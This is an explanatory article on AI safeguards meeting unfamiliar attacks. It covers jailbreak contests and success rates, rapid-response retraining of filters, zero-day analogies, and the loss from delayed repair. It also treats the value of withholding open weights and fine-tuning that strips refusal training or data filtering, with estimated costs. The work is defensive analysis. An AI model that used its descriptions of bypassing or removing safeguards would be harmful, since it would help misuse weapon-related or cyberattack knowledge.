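# AI safeguards that must work the first time they meet a new adversary

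## What makes a first encounter different

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or enabling harm. The most familiar ones apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and limit what they can do, for instance by denying them internet access. Many developers now combine several such measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence in depth. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, uses a broader definition. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also includes measures that keep dangerous users from accessing a system and measures that keep the other safeguards effective over time.

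Unlike most safety equipment, an AI safeguard faces an adversary that searches for ways to make it fail. The adversary may be a person, a group, another AI system, or in some cases the guarded model itself. A builder therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the adversary presumably wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by much the same features. Somebody who can only type messages into another company's chatbot, without knowing what filters it uses, has far fewer options than somebody who has a copy of the model and can retrain it.

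In much of the older research on image recognition, the threat model let the adversary change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, a space small enough for researchers to search thoroughly or even prove things about. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that work on language models almost always leaves the space of attacks unbounded, because any input might draw out a harmful answer. However many attacks a builder tests, there will be inputs that nobody has tried.

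A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, and AISI has found one in every system it tested, although its experts now take longer to find one in some models. The usual measure of a safeguard's strength is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past it in a given test. In a public contest run by the testing firm Gray Swan in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and got past the safeguards 157,308 times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a success rate of 2.8% per attempt.

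Only 1,179 of the contestants achieved any break, although contestants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. If every message had carried the average 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded, so contestants must have differed greatly in skill, effort, or both. An attack success rate depends on who did the attacking, and the next person to try may be better than any of them.

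### Attack, discovery and repair

Most safeguards improve after they fail. Somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer learns of it through its own monitoring or an outside report, engineers close the gap, and attackers look for another. Software security has worked this way for decades. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) traces coordinated reporting to 1988, when a centre at the Software Engineering Institute began collecting reports of flaws and arranging fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think AI companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the main problem is finding out. By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered any concrete way to report one. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that yielded instructions for a chemical weapon, and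 received an automated reply.

When the cycle does run, it can work very well. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested six jailbreaking strategies against three language models with input filters. The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. Success rates for new attacks of the same form fell by 99.6% on average, while refusals of harmless users rose only slightly.

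In that experiment, repair began only after an attack had worked, and the researchers assumed that the developer would detect a harmful answer only after the user had received it. The procedure therefore could not help anyone harmed by that first answer. Peng and colleagues warn that relying on rapid response alone may not be enough where a single malicious output can directly do substantial harm.

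A first encounter is the first time a deployed safeguard meets an attack or attacker unlike those its builders designed and tested it for. The builders can find and fix any weaknesses the attack exposes only afterwards, so protection during the encounter depends on what they put in place without having seen the attack.

### Three grades of novelty

"Unlike" covers a wide range, and it helps to separate three grades.

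The mildest case is a new instance of a known attack, such as the same idea in different wording or a different code. Peng and colleagues also tested this, by leaving a variant of each strategy out of the filter's retraining. Success rates on these variants fell by 93.6%. That is a strong result, but the variants kept 6.4% of their original success rate, compared with 0.4% for attacks of the form the filter had seen, so even a small change from the examples made the filter less effective.

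A new family of attacks is harder to stop than a variant of a known one. Suppose a filter judges each message separately because every attack its builders knew of put the whole request in one message. Attackers then start spreading a request over a long conversation in which no single message looks wrong. More examples of single-message attacks will not help, because the filter does not examine the conversation as a whole. Somebody has to notice this and redesign the filter. The retraining experiment did not test this case, because the defender had at least one example from each of the six strategies. The line between a variant and a new family is also blurry. Rando and colleagues note that the field has no clear standard for which inputs count as novel, so two honest testers could classify the same attack differently.

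The most novel case is a new kind of attacker, with abilities no earlier one had. Such an attacker may even use old techniques. Many safeguards hold partly because attacking them is tedious, slow or expensive, and an attacker without those limits can get through by persistence alone. AI systems are the obvious candidates. Vassilev and colleagues describe set-ups in which one model writes jailbreaks for another while a third judges the results. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the length of tasks that leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up.

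Human attackers already differ in ability. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated what it would cost a low-effort attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attackers with real expertise found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, even though the models had not changed.

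### Novelty and recoverability

Known attacks can be as dangerous as new ones. In May 2026 FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a publicly available jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, worked on it unchanged. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among those domains. FAR.AI later compared four models and found universal jailbreaks for two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 respectively. Every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed.

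How new an attack is and how bad its consequences are have to be judged separately. A failure is irrecoverable if its damage cannot be repaired and there is no second attempt. The same output filter can face a new or familiar attack, with recoverable or irrecoverable consequences, in any combination, depending on how the attack arrives and what the filter is meant to stop.

| | The damage can be made good | The damage cannot be made good |
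|---|---|---|
| **Known attack** | An old trick gets an insult past the filter | An old trick, never repaired, releases the one fact a weapon-maker lacked |
| **New attack** | An unfamiliar trick gets insults past the filter until engineers understand it | An unfamiliar trick releases that fact before anyone knows the trick exists |

When an old trick beats a filter that guards against insults, a user reads something unpleasant, and the developer apologises and fixes the hole. A new family of attacks lets through more insults over more days, because the fix takes longer to work out. Each insult still does only a small amount of harm, so the total grows roughly in line with the number of insults, and a quick fix keeps that number down. A developer can reasonably release such a filter expecting it to fail now and then.

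If the same filter instead guards a single disclosure that would let someone make a weapon, the first success does all the harm at once, and a repair the next morning protects only against other people. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gray Swan measured a 2.9% chance of a break per attempt for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about biological weapons, among the lower figures in its newest reports. That rate would be acceptable in a filter for insults, but it means that ten attempts succeed at least once about a quarter of the time, and 24 attempts do so more often than not.

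This calculation is crude because attempts are not independent, as the contest figures suggest, and breaking a model in a test is not the same as obtaining a fact that completes a weapon. It is also fair to object that real misuse seldom depends on one answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacking leading models, Davies contrasts one-off toxic remarks with harmful processes that take many exchanges, and universal jailbreaks matter for the latter. If a plot needs weeks of help, the developer has weeks to notice, and fixing the safeguard after an attack begins regains much of its value. Peng and colleagues also hope that people may try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for a dangerous purpose, so that the defender first sees the attack in a harmless case.

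Both points are sound, and they make the right-hand column smaller than it first appears. But they depend on facts about attackers that a developer can rarely check. How much a single answer helps depends on what the person asking already knows, and an attacker with one serious purpose has good reason not to practise where others can see.

### Undoing, making good and changing

The word "irreversible" hides three different conditions, which need not occur together.

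An action may be impossible to undo even when the harm it causes can be repaired. If an AI assistant sends a customer a rude email, nobody can unsend it, but an apology may settle the matter. A loss may be permanent even when the action that caused it is easy to reverse. A system that cuts a hospital's power can restore it within minutes, but a patient may already have died. A safeguard may also be impossible to change, whether or not its failure has caused harm yet. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot fix the refusal training in other people's copies.

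Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in 2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak that drew out help with cyberattacks. Because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, it could stop the service and change the safeguards, but neither step could remove any harmful answers that users had already saved. A developer who says it can always patch its safeguards has addressed only the last of the three conditions, not the loss.

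### Three questions for every case

The harm from a safeguard's first failure depends on both the attack and the other layers of defense behind the safeguard. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares good design to an aircraft that can land with one engine out. If a second layer holds, the failure of the first may do almost no harm, but if all the layers share a weakness, they can fail together.

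Before a first encounter, builders can attack their own safeguards and study failures that did little damage, but how much this reveals about an unfamiliar attacker is uncertain. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, described a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to assist with cyberattacks.

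First encounters differ in how much can be corrected afterwards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* assumes that people will find new ways around safeguards once a model is in use. It proposes that developers keep measuring the risk throughout deployment, so that they can strengthen the safeguards or restrict the service in time. That works where somebody can still act and the damage is still small. Much can usually still be corrected after an attack that uses a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before the defender knows of it or has a fix. Much less can be corrected when a model's weights have been published, and the argument that superintelligent AI must be aligned on the first try assumes that nobody could correct anything after a failure.

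## Repairing a safeguard after the first attack

Software companies have decades of experience repairing products after unforeseen attacks, and researchers have measured how long the repairs take. Many of these attacks used zero-days, flaws named for the number of days the vendor has known about them (Ablon and Bogart, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation, 2017). Bilge and Dumitras, in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), count flaws that attackers used before the public learned of them, while Google's analysts count flaws that attackers used before a patch was available, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

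An AI developer that meets an unfamiliar jailbreak is in much the same position as a vendor hit by a zero-day.

### From first use to full repair

Bilge and Dumitras divide the life of a software flaw into stages. A programmer introduces a bug, and attackers find it and begin to use it quietly. Later the vendor discovers it and the public hears of it. Antivirus companies then release signatures that recognise the attack, the vendor releases a patch, and customers install the patch on one machine after another. The danger ends only when every machine has the patch. The stages do not always come in this order, and usually nobody can establish whether the attackers or the vendor found the flaw first.

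The exposure window is the time between the first use of a flaw and the installation of a fix everywhere. It includes the time defenders need to notice the attack, write a fix and install it. In ordinary software, installation can take a long time, and attackers keep exploiting many flaws after patches are released. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers hardly has this problem, because one change to the filter protects every user at once (a developer that has released the model's weights cannot repair other people's copies). For a hosted model, the length of the window depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the attack and how hard the flaw is to fix.

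### How long zero-days last

Nobody records an attack they have not noticed, so how long attacks go unnoticed is difficult to measure. Bilge and Dumitras used old records from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered about 300 million files that its customers had downloaded on 11 million computers since 2008. After a flaw became public and Symantec learned to recognise the malicious files that exploited it, the researchers could search the records for those files. If a customer had downloaded one before the flaw became public, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

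Attackers had used the 18 zero-days found this way for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. These figures are lower bounds, because some attacks may have started before the records did. They also exclude the time customers took to install a patch afterwards.

Ablon and Bogart measured how long a flaw stays secret when the people who found it keep it to themselves. Their data covered more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) collected over 14 years. The exploits survived for an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of undisclosed flaws within a year. After finding a usable flaw, the explo developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

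Both studies are now old, and Google publishes more recent counts. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) recorded 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers use an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026 (to August), up from 8 a month in 2025.

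### What AI has changed

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic reports that attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. But they exploited 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts think most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that vendors had already patched but some customers had not. Zero-day use also rose by more than a third.

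Attackers can work out what a flaw was from its published patch, and AI has made this much quicker. In November 2026 Google's analysts described the first attackers they had seen using an AI system to turn patches into working exploits with no human involved. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) also describes two flaws in print-management software. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on similar tools began to hit hundreds of organisations, so customers who wait a week to install a patch can now be too late.

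The average delay between a patch and the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released. A few very early attacks can lower the average a lot, so a negative average does not mean that most flaws are zero-days.

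Defenders also use AI. Google Cloud describes using tools such as Big Sleep and CodeMender to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws, so the tools find serious problems. Their benefit is harder to count than the attackers' gains because cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without a public record, and a flaw fixed in time never appears in the attack statistics.

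AI has done its most visible damage after a patch is released but before it is installed, and a hosted AI model has almost no such delay. Its developer can also change a filter without publishing the change, although attackers may still learn something by probing the filter.

### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples. They were pessimistic about building a filter that withstands every attack. Researchers had publicly broken some of the best defences for language models within hours of their release, and a decade of work on fooling image-recognition systems had brought little progress in defending them.

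Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, tested six published jailbreaking strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all guarded by the same input filter. The attacks the defender could learn from, the test attacks and the altered versions each used a separate set of 100 harmful requests, so the defender could not succeed just by memorising forbidden topics. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked.

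All five repair methods started with machine-written attacks that imitated a successful one but made other harmful requests. The methods differed in how they used these imitations.

| Repair method | How it works | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the filter | The filter learns from the imitations and from harmless messages | Largest reduction on both the same attacks and altered ones |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns, and the system blocks any message that matches one | Nearly as quick to learn, but lost more of its effect on altered attacks |
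| Classifying embeddings | A simple statistical model sorts messages by a numerical summary of their content | Also weakened markedly on altered attacks |
| Showing examples | The filter sees the five most similar known attacks while it judges a message | Held up better on altered attacks than patterns or embeddings |
| Adding a reminder | The system appends text to the user's message to keep the model from complying | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more imitations |

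After a single example, the retrained filter let through 99.6% fewer of the same attacks (a more than 240-fold reduction) and 93.6% fewer altered ones (more than 15-fold). Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Without them, the filter let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both kinds, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less reliably.

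This is good evidence that a single example can be enough for a repair. It is weak evidence of how long a repair takes, because the benchmark counts the examples a defender needs, not the hours spent finding them. The researchers also prepared the altered attacks beforehand, so no attacker studied the repaired filter and tried again. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

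Anthropic has since trained filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on machine-written examples before an attack instead of after it. In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far the software industry's system for reporting flaws could be applied to AI safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Rapid response works well if attackers need longer to find a new class of attack than the developer needs to block the previous one, and automation makes that less likely. An attacker who can produce new classes faster than the developer can block them would always have a way past the safeguard, however good each repair was.

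### When faster repair stops helping

The value of a quick repair depends on how much harm comes before it and how much would come after. Suppose an attack has just got through for the first time. Let *H* be the harm of that first success, *r* the number of further successes per day, *h* the harm of each, and *T* the number of days exposed. The expected loss is then

*L* = *H* + (*r* × *h* × *T*)

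A faster repair reduces *T* but not *H*. For example, each success against a filter for insults might do one unit of harm, with 200 more successes every day. Each success against a filter that guards a dangerous disclosure might do a million units of harm, with another success only once in a thousand days.

| | Fixed after 30 days | Fixed after 3 days | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many small harms** | 1 + (200 × 1 × 30) = 6,001 | 1 + (200 × 1 × 3) = 601 | 90% |
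| **One very large harm** | 1,000,000 + (0.001 × 1,000,000 × 30) = 1,030,000 | 1,000,000 + (0.001 × 1,000,000 × 3) = 1,003,000 | 2.6% |

Repairing the insult filter ten times faster removes 90% of the loss, but even an instant repair of the other safeguard would leave 97% of its loss.

If every success does the same harm, so that *h* equals *H*, the formula becomes *L* = *H* × (1 + *rT*). The product *rT* is the number of repeats the developer should expect before the fix, which is 6,000 for the insult filter and 0.03 for the dangerous disclosure. Faster repair can remove most of the loss only if *rT* is well above one, and speeding it up further gains almost nothing once *rT* is far below one.

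A quick repair may still be worth having in the second case, though it cannot be the main protection. It saves 27,000 units there, five times as much as in the first case, because a second disaster would be so harmful that even a small chance of one matters. When a failure is fully irrecoverable and leaves no second attempt, the second term is zero, and the only useful measures are those that make the first successful attack less likely or less harmful.

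In reality *r* changes during the window. Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after a flaw became public. If one attack a day succeeds during the 300 days a flaw is secret, and a thousand a day succeed during the week after it becomes public, then 300 attacks succeed in the secret period and 7,000 in that week. This is a strong reason to repair a safeguard quickly once a jailbreak is circulating online.

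However, the secret attacks may be worse. Fifteen of the 18 zero-days reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. The longest-lived, in use for 30 months before disclosure, was one of four that the Stuxnet worm used against industrial control systems. An attacker with a valuable target has reason to use a flaw sparingly, so a low *r* can come with a high *h*.

### Noticing in time

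Peng and colleagues write that for rapid response to work outside the laboratory, the developer has to notice and repair new jailbreaks in time, and each failure has to do fairly little harm.

Software companies have often failed to notice attacks promptly, and faster repair does little to make up for that. If an attack runs unnoticed for 312 days and the vendor then shortens its repair from ten days to one, the total exposure falls from 322 days to 313, less than 3%. Companies have since become much better at noticing attacks, at least in ordinary cases. In investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant in 2025, intruders of all kinds went undetected for a median of 14 days, but those engaged in espionage went undetected for 122 days, and some who used one particular piece of malware for nearly 400 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 52% of cases, the victims found the first evidence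 themselves.

The other victims learned of the attack from someone else, sometimes from the attackers. Charrier and colleagues describe a group that was exploiting Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. In late September a criminal group began emailing executives, saying it had their data and demanding money. Extortionists have to reveal themselves eventually, but someone who gets instructions for a weapon from an AI model can stay silent.

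Every conversation with a hosted model passes through the developer's own servers, which gives AI developers a clear advantage over software vendors, but they still have to recognise the harmful conversations. In the rapid-response experiment, the model that judged the answers also determined which attacks counted as successes, so an attack it misjudged as harmless would have counted as a failure. The experiment therefore shows only how well a developer can repair a safeguard against attacks it can recognise. Tests of monitoring can also mislead. In a case study AISI published in November 2026, the choice of attacks undermined claims that a monitor was reliable.

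Developers can also learn of flaws early through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report them. Peng and colleagues recommend bounties and cite a programme that Anthropic ran for its models in 2024. Unlike monitoring, a bounty can reveal a jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm, because an honest finder may report it first. The developer can then repair the safeguard before the first successful attack, avoiding *H* as well as the later losses.

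A bounty programme can fix an attacker's jailbreaks only if honest searchers find the same ones. In the RAND figures, outsiders disclosed only 5.7% of the secret software flaws in a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on whether the US government should disclose the flaws it knows of, puts the chance of rediscovery in the first 90 days at under 1%, but cautions that the data are few and may not be typical. Searchers may well find the same jailbreaks more often than they find the same software flaws, because so many people attack the same few models. If they don't, a bounty programme may fix dozens of jailbreaks a year without fixing those a particular attacker uses.

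Private buyers can also outbid bounties. When Bilge and Dumitras wrote in 2013, software companies offered up to $60,000 for an attack on a well-defended product, while private buyers paid up to $500,000. A bounty therefore mainly attracts people who would rather not sell to those buyers. Developers must also read the reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that most leading AI companies have given outsiders no concrete way to send them.

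### Repairing in time

The second condition looks easier for AI developers to meet. Earlier research found that Microsoft and Apple had both left some known software flaws unpatched 180 days after disclosure. By comparison, the best repair in the rapid-response experiment required one round of training on roughly ten to twelve thousand messages, which is a small job for the field. The developer must also test and deploy the new filter, and Peng and colleagues stress that this takes well-rehearsed procedures as well as a good algorithm.

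The researchers' results cover attacks for which retraining an input filter was the right remedy. They warn that future techniques may be harder to stop, and a new family of attacks may require a redesign that takes weeks. Haste could also make a filter refuse more harmless requests. Refusals hardly rose in the experiment, but the researchers trained the filter on ordinary conversations from the same collection they tested it on, which they think partly explains the good result. A developer that makes many hurried repairs with less representative data might annoy its users considerably more.

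A developer with no repair ready can restrict or suspend the service. This ends the exposure at once, whatever the attack, but it also cuts off every legitimate user. Doing this for a few days is reasonable when the possible harm is large, and it gives the engineers time to write a proper fix.

### Keeping the stakes low

The harm a safeguard failure does depends partly on how much help the attacker needs. Suppose a harmful project requires 30 days of successful exchanges with the model. If the developer notices the jailbreak and repairs the safeguard within five days, the attacker has received at most a sixth of that help, so *H* is small even though the completed project would have been terrible.

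The same project succeeds if the attacker stays hidden for 122 days, the median for spies in Mandiant's investigations. Five days may also be enough if they come at the right moment, such as when the attacker already has most of the answers from textbooks and is stuck on one step. A faster model can also shorten the project. An automated attacker might finish thirty days of human-paced exchanges in an afternoon, and a repair time that was safe last year would then be too long.

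The third condition therefore depends on whether the developer's total delay, including the time to notice the attack, is shorter than the time the attacker needs. This can vary within a topic such as biology or hacking. A developer can measure its own repair time fairly well, but it can only guess how long it will take to notice an attack it has never seen, or how much an unknown attacker already knows.

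### Attacks that nobody notices

Google's count of 90 zero-days in 2025 includes only those that somebody detected and disclosed, and vendors had issued patches for all of them. Charrier and colleagues saw attacks on web browsers fall to historic lows that year. They suggest that browsers may have become harder to attack and that attackers may have become better at hiding. A developer that receives few reports of jailbreaks likewise can't tell from that alone whether its safeguards are harder to break or attackers are better at hiding.

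The Symantec study gives some idea of how many attacks can go unnoticed. For 11 of the 18 zero-days it identified, nobody had previously known that attackers used the flaw before its disclosure, even though the flaw was by then public and listed in the standard databases. The method could not detect attacks on flaws that were still secret, and each year it also missed about eight zero-days that Symantec's own analysts knew of.

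A small share of unnoticed attacks can outweigh the gains from faster repair. Suppose a developer catches 90% of new jailbreaks and fixes each within five days, while the other 10% stay open for a year. The average exposure is (0.9 × 5) + (0.1 × 365), or 41 days. Cutting the repair time from five days to one lowers the average to about 37 days. Halving the share of missed jailbreaks, without speeding up repairs, lowers it to 23 days.

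Developers can find some of these attacks later if they keep good records. Bilge and Dumitras could study past attacks only because Symantec had kept years of old data, and an AI developer that has learned to recognise a new jailbreak can search its stored conversations in the same way. Many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days, and Kutscher points out that they then can't tell how an attacker got in if the intrusion lasted nearly 400 days. A developer that keeps conversations for longer has more private data to protect. A search may show who obtained a dangerous answer and when, and the developer can then close the account and warn the authorities, but the person still has the answer.

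## Releases and other decisions that cannot be taken back

A developer that runs its own model can search its records, close an account and change a filter on the day it learns of an attack. If it publishes the model's weights, it permanently gives up these options for every copy people download. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out how to weigh irreversible choices of this kind.

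### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner who can develop a natural area now or wait and decide later. Waiting leaves the owner free to develop next year, but once the land is developed, the wilderness cannot be recovered if it later proves valuable. The French economist Claude Henry analysed the same asymmetry in 1974. In their sense, an action is irreversible if it permanently removes choices that would otherwise have stayed open. Such an action may still turn out well, as when the developed land proves to be worth more than the wilderness.

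Arrow and Fisher found that an owner who expects to learn more should be slower to develop land than a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. Economists call this extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the owner is uncertain, cannot reverse the decision, and has some chance to learn in the meantime. Even an owner who does not mind risk and cares only about the average result should count it.

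Suppose a developer can publish a model now or one period later. The model earns 10 in each period it is public, and there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that will cost 200 once it is published. Over two periods, publishing now is worth 20 − (0.1 × 200), or 0. If the developer waits one period and learns whether the flaw exists, it publishes only if the model is sound, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. By waiting, the developer gives up 11 in expected earnings and avoids an expected loss of 20.

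Now suppose nobody can detect the flaw until the model is public. After waiting, the developer knows no more than before, and publishing would bring in one period's earnings instead of two, with the same risk. Its better choice is then never to publish, but that is worth 0, the same as publishing at the start, so the delay has gained nothing. Waiting helps only if the developer learns something that could change its decision.

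Most real tests fall between these two cases, because they find some flaws and miss others.

| What the developer does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 20 − (0.1 × 200) | 0 |
| Waits, learns for certain, publishes only a sound model | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Waits, runs a test that finds 80% of flaws, publishes if it finds none | (0.9 × 10) − (0.02 × 190) | 5.2 |
| Waits, learns nothing, publishes anyway | 10 − (0.1 × 200) | −10 |

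With these numbers, waiting helps only if the test finds more than about 53% of such flaws. A developer that spends the delay rerunning known attacks may well find a smaller share if the flaw is a weakness to an unfamiliar attack.

Waiting can be a mistake even when the developer would learn a great deal from it. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, publishing at once is worth 10 and waiting for a certain answer is worth 9.5. The answer is still worth 9.5 to a developer that has already decided to wait, but deciding to wait leaves it 0.5 worse off than publishing at once. Traeger (2014) distinguishes these two values in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already held back, while a related measure from investment theory, named after Dixit and Pindyck, is the net value of holding back. In this example, the net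 value is positive only if the chance of a flaw is above about 5.3%.

### What publication gives away

The filters and monitors that guard a hosted model run alongside it on the developer's computers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out and change the model itself. Because the developer cannot monitor or repair those copies, nothing limits *T*, the days of exposure in the formula for expected loss.

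Attackers also get unlimited time. They can experiment unobserved for months, or return to the same model file years later with a method that did not exist when the developer tested it. A safeguard in a published model will therefore keep facing new adversaries and methods for as long as anyone has a copy.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A safeguard for a published model has to be tamper-resistant, or hard to remove. The main threat is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Researchers measure resistance by the number of training steps or the computing time needed to restore a forbidden ability.

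Refusal training does badly by this measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary safety training had generally not lasted more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that even methods designed to resist tampering had consistently failed within several hundred. One explanation comes from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin layer of behaviour on top. A little more fine-tuning on the right task restores the abilities hidden by that layer.

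A well-known method called TAR simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Earlier tests had found that TAR held up poorly against real fine-tuning and made models less fluent, and O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run. They did test circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled on harmful topics. It worked well against people who could only type questions, but it quickly failed after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text unrelated to the forbidden subject. A customer who adapts a published model for a legitimate business could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

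Such results depend heavily on how hard the testers tried, because surviving a light test doesn't show that a method would survive a heavier one. O'Brien and colleagues compared their fine-tuning tests with those in ten earlier papers on models of at least a billion parameters, and theirs used the most steps and the most distinct examples.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can try to prevent the model from acquiring an ability instead of suppressing it afterward. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited data filtering to justify publishing weights.

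O'Brien and colleagues tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. Their filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a second program reviewed some flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two quizzes about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

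The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that this much fine-tuning would cost less than $100 in computing time, so someone with suitable documents who knew how to fine-tune a model could reverse the safeguard for that amount.

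Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse. A filtered model lacks the removed information, but it performed well when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, and the two methods together resisted several attacks better than either did alone. No combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may give little extra help in such cases, because a person who can find the document can also read it. They also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the quizzes.

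Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran a similar test on protein language models. These learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made every model worse at modelling viral proteins and left its performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering also worked better on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though that figure has a wide margin of error. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

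The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins and recovered nearly all the lost ability. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost between $47 and $79. It took three to six times as much computing as recovering the next-largest model, so Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the cost grew only in proportion to model size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000, which might put off a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

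The true barrier could be higher or lower than estimated. The estimate excludes the effort of finding the missing data, which matters little for proteins because most of the sequences are public, but could matter more in other fields. Attacks that take fewer resources than fine-tuning may also exist, and Maiwald and colleagues did not look for them. They trained only one model of each kind and measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Their most hopeful finding is that the models needed data from a particular viral family to model it well and did not readily learn to do so from other families. Controlling access to the data might therefore protect against misuse where filtering alone would not. The researchers published their results but withheld the trained models and the fine-tuning code, because those too could not have been recalled after release.

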